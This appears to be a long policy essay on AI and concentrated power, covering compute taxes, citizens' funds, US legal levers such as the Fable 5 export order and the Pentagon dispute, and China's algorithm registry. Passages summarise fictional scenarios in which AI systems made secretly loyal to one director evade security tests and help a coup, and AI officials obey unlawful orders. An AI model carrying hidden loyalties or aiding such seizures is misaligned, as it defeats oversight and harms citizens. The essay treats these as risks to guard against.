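*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) explains how economic change could lead people to lose political power. Governments have needed people to work, pay taxes and fight wars, which gave even selfish rulers a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies and had robotic soldiers would have much less reason to do so. Elections might continue while officials listened more to the few companies the state depended on. The paper argues that this could happen through ordinary incentives, without hostile AI or any single large advance in AI abilities.

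Oil is an imperfect precedent. Several Gulf monarchies live largely on oil, tax their citizens lightly and give them little say in government. But Norway had been a democracy for decades when it found oil in 1969, and it remained one. Institutions that already work when the money arrives may therefore survive it, although Norway still needed its people as workers and soldiers.

Trammell and Patel discuss a similar argument, that democracy spread because industrialisation gave workers economic power and could disappear when they lose it. They reply that the ability to destroy things also gives people power, and that AI might spread this ability, for example by helping more people make biological weapons. They hope that ordinary people would have enough of it to demand a voice, but not enough to cause a catastrophe. This is a poor basis for democracy, because any policy that succeeded in limiting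 misuse would also remove people's bargaining power, and a government would be more likely to treat people with that kind of power as terrorists than as voters.

Voting rights are a better defence. A majority with little income from work would have good reason to vote for redistribution. Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to be easier than it is today, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work by letting people keep high earnings. But votes only matter if soldiers and officials respect the result. A ruler with an obedient robotic army might ignore it, which would be an illegal seizure of power. Citizens are therefore in a stronger position if they secure their share of the income from AI while governments still need them.

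They may also resist earlier than Kulveit and colleagues fear. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios that combine uninterrupted technological progress with a gradual loss of human influence, and *Gradual Disempowerment* is one of its two main targets. People who are losing their jobs could interrupt that progress by striking or by electing a government that slows automation. They seem more likely to do this if millions lose work within a year than if labour's share shrinks slightly every year for decades.

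### Taxing income from capital

Most US federal revenue comes from income and payroll taxes, which depend heavily on wages. In an economy that no longer depends on labour, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) expect consumption taxes to become the main source of revenue, with capital taxes in support. If autonomous AI systems then came to use most resources, taxes on human consumption would raise little, and only capital taxes would still matter.

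Trammell and Patel want a global tax on capital, with higher rates for the rich. Without an international agreement, investors would put new money into countries with lower taxes. If an investor started with equal amounts in two countries and earned 5 per cent a year, it would take about a decade to have twice as much in the lower-tax country as in the other. At 100 per cent, it would take a year. The country that attracted the most capital might also grow too powerful for others to punish.

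Albrecht argues that workers would bear much of the cost of a tax on capital even if every country agreed to it, because people can avoid the tax by saving less. With fewer machines, workers would produce less and earn less. In Restrepo's model, total wages rise during the transition as compute becomes more abundant, so a tax that slowed its growth would hurt workers as a group. But workers whose jobs AI has already learned to do would benefit from scarcer compute, because it would make their replacements more expensive. In the model's long run, slower growth in compute no longer reduces wages, so taxing compute would do workers less harm later, when there would also be more income to tax.

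Albrecht also reports Basil Halperin's point that governments could still tax consumption or land. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally, would not discourage saving. But they add that capital ownership would still become completely concentrated in the long run. Everyone might then receive a comfortable income while a few families owned every data centre and could influence whoever set the payments.

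### What a chip register would add

Compute governance can make some of these policies easier to enforce. Tax officials may find it easier to count chips than to value a private company's software. A register of where chips are and who owns them would make a compute tax harder to avoid and help a competition authority see when a merger gave one company too much control. The register would also need to include large rentals, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the compute they use.

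None of this would redistribute ownership. If a competition authority split each of the five largest owners into ten companies, fifty boards would control the chips, but the same shareholders would own them at first. More competition would probably also lower the price of compute. People would then pay less for goods and services, but the limit on their wages would fall too.

Rules that restrict the supply of chips could make existing owners richer. At $3.92 an hour, the world's 20 million H100-equivalents would rent for about $690 billion a year if they were never idle. If a licensing system delayed new data centres and raised rents by 10 per cent, the owners would receive an extra $69 billion a year.

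### Compute taxes, public compute and citizens' shares

A tax of 50 cents per chip-hour would raise:

20 million × 8,760 hours × $0.50 ≈ $88 billion a year

That would pay each person in the world about $11 a year. Even the full $690 billion would come to only about $84 each, so compute is still far too small a tax base to replace anyone's wages. It would have to grow enormously, as it does in Restrepo's model.

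Governments could collect the tax from the few companies that make advanced chips, so that data centre owners would find it harder to avoid by moving. But the United States and Taiwan would collect most of the money, and people elsewhere would depend on them to share it. A tax on each chip would also cost a vaccine researcher as much as an advertiser, and it would not capture the profits a company makes from having a uniquely capable model. A tax on unusually high profits would be fairer, and Korinek and Lockwood count taxing such profits among the standard principles of taxation. But multinational companies are good at moving profits to countries that tax them less.

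Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns. A government could buy chips, rent them out and pay the income to citizens, whereas a public research centre mainly gives people access to computing. The government would have to keep buying chips to maintain its share. If it owned 5 per cent of the world's compute and stopped buying while the total tripled each year, its share would fall to about 0.6 per cent in two years. Public ownership would also give officials direct control of the machines that might make citizens unnecessary to them.

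A citizens' fund could own shares in chip makers, cloud providers, model developers and electricity companies, and pay everyone a dividend. Because it would hold all of these assets, its managers would not have to guess which will become scarce. Trammell and Patel favour related measures that give people their own capital, such as taxing large inheritances and subsidising small ones, perhaps with a payment to every child at birth. They also suggest making it easier for small savers to pool their money and for private companies to sell shares to the public.

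If people could sell their shares, ownership might soon be concentrated again. In 1992, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and a few investors gained control of some of the most valuable companies. If people could not sell, politicians might still cut the dividend. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut it by about half, and the state's highest court upheld the decision. A constitutional guarantee would protect the dividend better.

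The fund could also let citizens decide how it votes at company meetings, which would give them some control as well as income. They would still lose any vote against founders who hold a majority of the votes, unless the law also limited special voting shares. A citizens' fund seems the best of the three policies for preventing concentrated power, because it spreads ownership without giving the government control of the chips. It would need almost no compute governance, since a fund can buy shares in a company without knowing where its chips are.

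## Government control of AI compute in the United States

A government can control compute without owning any. An elected leader who wanted to stay in power could monitor who trains or runs AI, order a company to work for the government, or deny people chips, models or electricity. Most proposals for compute governance would mainly help officials monitor AI use and training. American presidents already have considerable power to deny access to these resources and limited power to give orders to companies, under laws that Congress wrote for wars, embargoes and arms sales.

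### The legal levers

| Lever | What triggers it | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences | Controlled goods, software or technology would go abroad or to a foreign national, or officials tell a company that it needs a licence | Deny access, and see what applicants disclose |
| Defense Production Act | The president decides that an order is necessary or appropriate for national defence | Command priority for federal orders, and see company records |
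| Emergency economic powers | The president declares an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad | Deny transactions that involve foreigners, and see the records |
| Procurement | An agency buys AI or decides that a supplier is a security risk | Deny contracts or attach conditions to them |
| Grid approval | A data centre needs a connection, or electricity runs short | Deny or delay power, mostly through states and utilities |

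The Commerce Department can impose an export licence requirement on a single company by letter, without a public hearing. Letting a foreigner inside the United States use controlled technology can count as an export, so this power also applies to American offices. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies in court. A company can still argue that officials broke the Constitution or exceeded their powers, but those cases are harder to win. The president's staff can also help draft the rules. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the Treasury and the National Security Council drafted the November 2026 rule on data centres abroad.

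The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president the clearest power to command companies. It can require a company to accept a federal order and fill it before other customers' orders, so a cloud provider might have to move chips from a start-up to the army. To control a product's general distribution in the civilian market, the president must also find that the product is scarce and essential to defence. President Biden used the act in his 2023 AI order to require companies to report large training runs. No court has decided whether a president could use the act to make a company retrain a model or drop a restriction. Most of the act lapses unless Congress renews it.

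The emergency powers come from a 1977 law, which was also the basis for the 2021 order on identity checks by cloud providers. They cover only dealings in which a foreigner has an interest, so a president would struggle to use them against an American company that serves Americans. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the law does not authorize tariffs.

The federal government can stop buying from a company without an emergency. It has less control over electricity, because states, local councils and utilities approve most connections for data centres. A 2025 Texas law also lets the state's grid operator cut power to large new data centres during a shortage. A president could more easily help a favoured project, for example by offering it federal land, than disconnect an existing data centre.

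### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to it and to Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone rather than separate its customers by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known US use of export controls on a specific frontier model.

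The order did not explain the danger in any detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak that made Fable find software flaws. It said the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in minimising the problem. It also said that no tester had found a jailbreak that worked broadly, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that three days before the order, a tester at Britain's AISI had announced "substantial progress" towards one. SiliconANGLE also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon had alarmed the Commerce Department with its own report of a jailbreak. Amazon invests in Anthropic and rents it chips, but also sells competing models.

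The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. Bove (2026) reports in *Fortune* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described two weeks of work to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

The government apparently aimed to limit misuse, and within hours it cut off every potential hacker's access to a model. If Anthropic was right about the other models, hackers lost little. Everyone else lost access too, and nobody outside the talks could judge whether the danger justified it. No public evidence suggests a political motive in this case. But an official who wanted to punish a company could use the same procedure, because "American interests" has no public definition and the order does not have to give detailed reasons.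 Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

The order restricted access to two models. Anthropic kept its chips and continued to offer its other models, so officials did not need new authority over compute to take a frontier model off the market.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense began over how the military could use Claude. The company signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic sought assurances that nobody would use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes.

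In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the Pentagon had threatened either to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to remove its limits or to label the company a supply-chain risk. He called the threats contradictory because one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other treated it as a danger. The Pentagon chose the label. The government had never before publicly applied it to an American company under the laws Congress wrote to protect military systems from enemy sabotage, according to a Reuters report published by Newsmax, *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's executives said the label could cost the company billions of dollars.

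Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had issued orders under two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one order on 26 March because his department appeared to have retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She ruled against the government again in August, writing that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government. The quotation comes from Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, apparently a repost of an ABC News report.

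A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other order, refusing to pause it in April and upholding it by two votes to one on 25 September. Anthropic builds its restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would change the model to block work the department considered authorised. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

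The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it on department work. The Washington ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using Claude, and Judge Lin's ruling on the separate order remains in effect. In late September Anthropic was still considering a further appeal.

The dispute shows how much pressure a government can put on an AI company under existing law. Anthropic kept its limits but lost a major customer. Within hours of the designation, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department, though it said its contract preserved similar limits. Under the majority's reasoning, a supplier takes a legal risk by building restrictions into a model, even if it is open about them. This risk matters more if alignment is easy, because developers could then make a model refuse or obey orders for unlawful surveillance with equal reliability,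 and a government could punish them for choosing refusal.

The dispute provides much less evidence about compute, because no official took Anthropic's chips, cut its electricity or stopped its training runs. Hegseth came closest in February, when he wrote on social media that no military contractor could do any commercial business with Anthropic. Amazon and Google are military contractors and rent Anthropic much of its compute, so a ban that broad would have cut off most of its chips. But the restriction the appeals court upheld concerns contractors' use of Claude in work for the department, and it doesn't stop Amazon from renting chips to Anthropic for everything else.

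### Announcements and legal powers in autumn 2026

Several announcements that autumn also created less legal power than their wording suggested. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called the accord a "constitution", according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that needs export licences or federal contracts may still hesitate to break a promise it made to the president in person.

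Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports. The force has 120 days, or until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and what the government should do about them. It will also look at how companies report hacks and other incidents. Trump has not said what powers it will have.

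However, its leaders already have powers of their own. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), Clayton's colleagues are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which investigates companies; a senior technology official at the Pentagon; and the director of the office that manages the federal workforce. They report to the president and the White House chief of staff. An ordinary review of AI policy would involve the same agencies, so their presence is not evidence of a plan to abuse power. But a president with such a plan could use this group to coordinate surveillance, investigations, contracts and the replacement of officials.

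The gap between announcement and law was widest on 20 November, when Trump said of American firms, "We're not going to allow companies to build data centers in other countries." He then said that they could, but that the government would "put a tremendous tax on them", according to Rainey (2026), *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them Outside*. He gave no rate or date and had not yet told his staff. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026) points out that the power to tax belongs to Congress and that Trump named no law he would use. By contrast, the chip rule published one day earlier took effect immediately.

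Even an empty threat can influence where a company builds. If the tax became law, it would also bring more American-owned compute into the United States, where a president could more easily seize or redirect it. A company with data centres in several countries is harder for any one government to control.

### How an incumbent could become entrenched

An incumbent becomes entrenched by using the powers of office to make losing it much less likely. Compute could help through favours to loyal companies. Suppose two companies apply for licences to equip data centres abroad, each with 100,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour. Officials approve the loyal company at once and make its critic wait a month:

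100,000 × 24 × 30 × $2 = $144 million

The critic loses up to $144 million in rent, and officials can blame the delay on a backlog. Other companies would notice which company had to wait. The government may not even need to ask for anything in return, because executives can guess that it would welcome a friendly model, a donation or silence.

Denying compute to political opponents would be much harder. Suppose an opposition party wants a 30-billion-parameter model to write a different 500-token message to each of 160 million voters. That is 8 × 10^10 tokens, which require:

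8 × 10^10 × 2 × (30 × 10^9) = 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP

At the chip speed Sastry and colleagues assume, one server with eight Nvidia H100s could finish the work in about 24 days. The party could rent that server almost anywhere or use a few dozen gaming cards instead. Denial of compute is more dangerous for an opponent who needs the best models, such as a rival developer or a state government trying to test the AI that federal agencies use.

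Replacing officials takes more compute, but the government could find it. It has roughly two million civilian employees. At 10^15 FLOP per second for each job, or about four jobs per chip, replacing all of them would take:

2,000,000 / 4 = 500,000 chips

That is less than a third of the compute that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used in December 2025. If each job took only 10^13 FLOP per second, 5,000 chips would be enough. In 2026 the government lacked AI that could do the work. Anyone who inspected the data centres later would probably see such a programme, but it would look like an effort to save money and might well be one.

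Davidson and colleagues point out that governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. With cheap AI labour, a leader could investigate every opponent for minor offences while ignoring those of friends. Human officials can also refuse orders. In October 1973 the attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. A third official dismissed him instead, but the episode caused public outrage, and Nixon resigned ten months later. An AI system trained to put the president's instructions first would have dismissed the prosecutor without objecting. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, a popular president orders such systems for the whole executive branch, with only minimal checks that their actions are legal. Some officials resign in protest, but the courts let the plan go ahead.

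Another of their scenarios continues to the end of democracy. A head of state cites national security to put all frontier AI development under a new agency, and keeps the best systems for personal use. These systems help the ruling party win by a landslide and help the leader watch and prosecute opponents. The leader then stages a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign power and claims emergency powers. Eventually the leader dissolves the legislature, and nobody is strong enough to object.

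These scenarios assume AI far more capable than anything available in 2026. In the real elections that November, the president's party lost both houses of Congress, so whatever influence he had over AI companies did not prevent those losses.

### Project Prometheus and a single national project

Davidson and colleagues' longest warning about centralisation is a fictional scenario in which the American government launches Project Prometheus in 2030 to protect the country, combining its frontier AI development and compute under one authority. The project's director, Nathan Reeves, gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He comes to fear that the Pentagon will turn the technology into a weapon, so he has his systems make every later generation secretly loyal to him. Security tests miss this loyalty, because nobody outside the project has AI good enough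 to detect it, and the army buys the systems. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves sends combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

A president who builds a single project to gain control of AI may end up giving that control to the project's director instead. Even voters who trust the president therefore have reason to worry about the director.

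In 2024 a congressional commission called for an AI programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Supporters say that foreign spies would find it harder to steal from a single well-guarded project than from several companies. They also say that a single project would end the race between American developers, which tempts each of them to cut corners, and that it could spend more on safety.

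Davidson and colleagues accept these benefits but recommend against centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If there are several comparable projects, each can test the others' systems for secret loyalties, and the army can buy from more than one. Competitors also have a commercial reason to release their best models, whereas a monopoly can restrict them to a few officials.

Epoch AI estimates that five leading American developers together used the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s in December 2025, with the largest barely ahead of the second. Chinese companies owned about 1 million, not counting smuggled or rented chips. A single project combining the five American developers would therefore have had about six times as much compute as all Chinese companies combined, and no comparable American competitor to check its work.

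Easy alignment would weaken the case for a single project. Ending the race matters most when a hurried developer might lose control of its AI, which is unlikely if alignment is easy. The remaining benefit is better protection against theft and misuse. A single project could keep its strongest models from criminals, but it could not recall open-weight models that people had already downloaded. Easy alignment would also make it easier for someone like Reeves to build systems that reliably serve one person.

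If a government centralises anyway, Davidson and colleagues want the legislature to approve senior appointments, several officials to share the most important decisions, and courts, congressional committees and preferably allied countries to oversee the project. They would also let several companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them. That would spread the benefits but protect only weakly against Reeves, because every company would start from a model that might already be loyal to him. Keeping at least one independent developer with enough compute to train its own frontier model would protect better against secret loyalties, though it would also give spies a second target.

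### Courts, Congress, states and rival firms

American courts can stop a president who acts openly. In April 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later. Judge Lin blocked one of the orders against Anthropic about a month after the designation. But the Fable order lasted 18 days and apparently ended before any court had ruled on it. A leader with AI that works around the clock could do a lot in eight weeks. Secrecy is an even bigger problem, because a company can't challenge an order it doesn't know about, and the public can't react if the company isn't allowed to disclose the order. Anthropic announced the Fable order on the day it arrived. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security, as the majority in Washington did.

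Congress controls spending and taxes, can demand documents, and can let the Defense Production Act lapse, but it rarely moves fast. The Remote Access Security Act was still waiting in the Senate ten months after the House passed it. To end a declared emergency, Congress must pass a resolution that the president can veto. In 2019 Trump vetoed both resolutions Congress passed to end his emergency over the Mexican border. The Democratic majorities that take office in January 2027 will be able to hold hearings and call witnesses. Classified projects are harder to examine, since few members of Congress have access and fewer have staff who understand the technology. Davidson and colleagues therefore want Congress to build its own technical expertise.

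States and towns have more say over new data centres than over existing ones. IBTimes UK cites a count by Ballotpedia in which voters favoured limits on data centres in 53 of the 54 local measures decided by 20 November. Such votes can delay a building for years, but they do not affect chips that are already running. A state regulator can see how much electricity a data centre uses, but not what its computers are doing. The states' best protection against entrenchment is that they run the elections, so a president who wanted to falsify a national result would have to get past officials in many states, some from the other party.

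Rival firms can react fastest. When Fable disappeared, its customers could switch to another company's model the same evening. A competitor's researchers are also among the few people who can recognise a suspicious AI system, and a secret shared by several companies is more likely to leak than one kept within a single project. But companies compete for the government's favour as well as for customers, and each gains when officials punish another. OpenAI's quick agreement with the Pentagon shows how easily a government can replace a supplier that refuses its terms.

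A law could make these restraints faster while keeping the power to act in an emergency. Officials could still suspend a model or claim priority for its chips at once, but within two days they would have to give written reasons to the company, a court and the leaders of both parties in Congress. The order would lapse after two weeks unless the court approved it. In the Fable case, the government would have had to persuade a judge by 26 June. Such a law would restrain a president who obeys courts, but one who ignored them might be stopped only if the people who run the data centres refused to carry out the order.

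## State-directed computing and the algorithm registry in China

China's leaders have two systems designed for computing itself, whereas an American president who wanted to control AI would have to rely on laws written for other purposes. Under the algorithm registry, companies must report services that could sway public opinion to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. The national computing network is a set of plans, subsidies and trading platforms that influences where companies and local governments build data centres and who can use them.

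A company must file with the registry because of the influence its service might have, even if the service runs on a single chip. The computing network's planners manage the supply of chips and electricity and do not need to know what a customer's chatbot tells people.

### What companies have to file

The registry began with rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that picks the next video or ranks search results. The rules took effect in March 2022 and require filings from services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" (DigiChina's English translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, 2022). Within ten working days of launch, the provider must submit its own name, the algorithm's type and intended use, a self-assessment and the text it intends to publish. If the documents are complete, officials have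 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the provider must display. A provider that files false information can lose its number and, in serious cases, be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000).

The government then extended the filing duty to synthetic media in January 2023 and to generative AI that August. The synthetic-media rules cover companies that supply the technology as well as those that offer it to the public, according to a law-firm survey, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026). A chatbot provider therefore often has to file its algorithm with the central regulator and its service with a provincial office, which *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls "dual filing". Since 9 November 2026 companies have used one website for all these filings, as the Cyberspace Administration of China announced in *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026).

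A company that only connects its app to another company's filed model goes through a separate procedure, called registration, at the local office. Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a guide for businesses, describes a company that thought its supplier's filing was enough until local inspectors told it otherwise. The guide also explains that the generative AI rules do not cover research or internal tools that a company does not offer to the Chinese public.

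None of these duties depends on compute. A developer could train a model with 10^26 FLOP and use it only in its own laboratory without filing it as a generative AI service, while a start-up with a small public chatbot would have to file. For political manipulation, influence is a better trigger than a compute threshold, since the Brexit accounts that Puri studied needed no more than a gaming graphics card. But a trigger based on influence works only on businesses that want to operate openly. A fraudster who runs an open-weight model at home offers no public service and is very unlikely to submit a self-assessment.

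### What the regulator learns

The published part of a filing contains very little information. In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) looked at the first thirty filings and found descriptions so general that an outsider could have guessed them. The social network Weibo, for instance, explained that it compiles its list of popular searches by adding up three kinds of popularity and multiplying the total by an "interaction rate coefficient".

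The registry's user manual shows that companies must give the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) more information than the public sees. They have to name each training data set and its source, state whether the algorithm uses biometric or other personal information, and upload a security self-assessment. Sheehan and Du found no sign that officials get the code. They also doubted whether the CAC had the expertise to understand everything it received, citing a report that ByteDance employees had to use metaphors to explain their algorithms to officials.

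Under the 2022 rules, the security assessment lets officials go beyond the form by examining a service themselves and ordering changes, and the provider has to keep network records and give technical help. In February 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee published detailed tests for generative AI in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. Testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a sample of permitted ones.

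The committee's list of 31 risks begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the political system, though it also includes discrimination and breaches of privacy. A company could use the same refusal training for any list officials chose. If alignment were easy, companies could pass the tests with little effort, and the censorship would be more reliable.

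ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* asks whether the generative AI filing is a simple registration or in effect a licence, which would let the government control which models go online. The 2022 algorithm rules resemble a registration system, because officials must issue a filing number once the documents are complete. The generative AI procedure looks more like a licence, because the model must pass tests and a service without a number risks removal from app stores. Mondaq's guide also treats filing as a step before launch.

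### More than a thousand services

The number of filings has grown quickly, especially since the spring of 2026:

| Date | Generative AI services filed | Average added per month since the previous date | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 37 | 435 |
| End of February 2026 | 796 | 24 | 481 |
| End of April 2026 | 868 | 36 | 530 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 61 | 731 |
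| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 67 | 955 |

The latest totals come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The earlier totals come from four sources, either directly or by adding and subtracting their figures: Mondaq's guide, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). ABC Color warns that the totals do not count models or companies.

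The separate algorithm filings are more numerous. In April 2025 the consultancy Trivium China collected them in a spreadsheet for *Seeking the next DeepSeek*. Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry* counts 3,739 generative tools from about 2,353 companies in that spreadsheet and notes that no other country publishes anything comparable. The public can therefore learn which Chinese companies offer AI services, but not what most of them told the regulator.

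Filing sped up after the CAC began a campaign in April 2026 whose stated targets included unfiled models. In the first phase, officials acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents and removed over 6 million pieces of information, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】內地整治AI應用亂象行動首階段處置逾1.4萬款違規AI產品*. Huawei added a check for filing numbers to its app store. The campaign probably explains part of the increase in filings, but the market was also growing fast, with more than 700 million people in China using generative AI by June.

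### Censorship, consumer protection and misuse

Content control is the best-documented use of these rules. Providers of recommendation algorithms must promote "mainstream value orientations" on front pages and lists of popular searches, and generative AI services must respect socialist values. A 2025 guide on emergencies, described in Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, puts serious violations of those values in the same category as large data leaks. The campaign group Human Rights in China writes in its *Digital Rights Report July 2026* that political requirements increasingly shape the design of AI systems.

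The regulator also protects consumers and workers. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that the 2022 rules gave new rights to people who receive recommendations and protected gig workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm. In a campaign that started in late 2024, the CAC and other agencies told platforms to stop using algorithms to charge some customers more than others, trap users in narrow feeds or exploit delivery drivers. In April 2026, the CAC had local officials summon and warn the operators of three ByteDance products that had failed to label AI-generated content properly, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】內地網信部門查處多款字節AI產品，涉未落實生成合成內容標識要求* (2026). Such labels can help keep people from being tricked by fake videos, whatever the regulator's other motives.

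There is less evidence about misuse that could cause a catastrophe. etnet reports that during the 2026 campaign the developer MiniMax identified and blocked people using its AI to write viruses and phishing software. MiniMax could do this because it could see what its users were doing, much as Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 espionage campaign by monitoring accounts. The filing gave officials a known company to hold responsible, but it did not expose those users. The published totals do not separate malware from pornography or political speech, so they cannot show how much of the regulator's effort goes into preventing serious harm.

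### East Data, West Compute

China started the computing network because most of its internet users and technology companies are in the east, while the west has cheaper land and plenty of wind and solar power. In February 2022 four central agencies, including the CAC, approved a programme called "East Data, West Compute", which named eight hubs. Four are around Beijing, Shanghai, the Guangdong coast, and Chengdu and Chongqing. The others are in Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia.

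Data centres in the hubs' main clusters had to fill at least 65 per cent of their racks and limit the electricity they used for cooling and other overheads. A December 2023 plan called for the hubs to account for at least 60 per cent of the country's new compute by the end of 2025. New data centres there were to get more than 80 per cent of their electricity from renewable sources.

Distance matters less for training a model than for answering a user, but slow connections would still make the western hubs less attractive. In October 2024 the industry ministry reported that data could travel between the national hubs within 20 milliseconds (方, *工信部：我国生成式人工智能服务大模型的注册用户超6亿*). The ministry also said it wanted a single national market for compute and would encourage large data centres in western regions with clear cost advantages.

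Another plan, from May 2025, aims to connect the country's public computing centres under common standards by 2028. Centres would list idle chips in a standard format on a platform where customers could find them and send jobs. Computing is less interchangeable than electricity on a grid, because software written for Nvidia's chips may need a lot of work before it runs well on Huawei's. Kong and Li (2026), in *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”*, treat the network, domestic chips and data centres as the foundation of national AI policy.

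The official internet information centre put China's AI compute at 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026, up 177 per cent in a year, according to UDN's *大陸生成式AI用戶破7億 普及率逾5成 從「嘗鮮」走入日常* (2026). One EFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second. If the figure refers to 16-bit operations, as official figures for AI compute usually do, it equals:

2,185 × 10^18 / 10^15 ≈ 2.2 million Nvidia H100s

The official total is plausible when compared with Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese companies owned about 1 million H100-equivalents six months earlier. This is because the official total grew by about two-thirds every half-year and may include chips that Epoch did not count.

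### Vouchers and domestic chips

Local governments influence who gets compute mainly by making it cheaper. 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026), a notice from the Shanghai city government, offers vouchers for renting AI chips, using other companies' models and buying training data. It favours fields such as self-driving cars, robots, science, health care and city management. The supplier cannot belong to the applicant's corporate group, presumably to stop companies from claiming subsidies for paying themselves. Applicants can apply directly, or a compute supplier can apply for them through the city's scheduling platform.

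A company that is refused a voucher can still rent chips at full price, so vouchers give officials less power than licences would. Still, a start-up that depends on vouchers has reason to choose projects that city officials like. The platform could also give officials some record of who rents compute and for what.

In November 2025 Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that Chinese authorities had told data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips, and that projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. The same month, the *Financial Times* reported that several local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. These measures guarantee sales for Huawei and other Chinese chip makers and reduce China's exposure to American export controls. Those benefits are enough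 to explain the measures without assuming any plan to control users.

UDN reports that a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips has begun operating. If the network came to depend on such clusters, foreign governments would have less influence over China's compute and the Chinese government would have more.

### Local rivalry, idle chips and private clouds

Central planners have less control than maps of the computing hubs suggest. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* describes a free-for-all in which local governments use money to compete for AI companies. Beijing's city government even treats filings as a contest. Its *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial* (2026) cites more than 200 filed models in the city, 30 per cent of the national total. Officials who want their city to come first have little reason to make filing difficult or to send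 a profitable data centre to Gansu.

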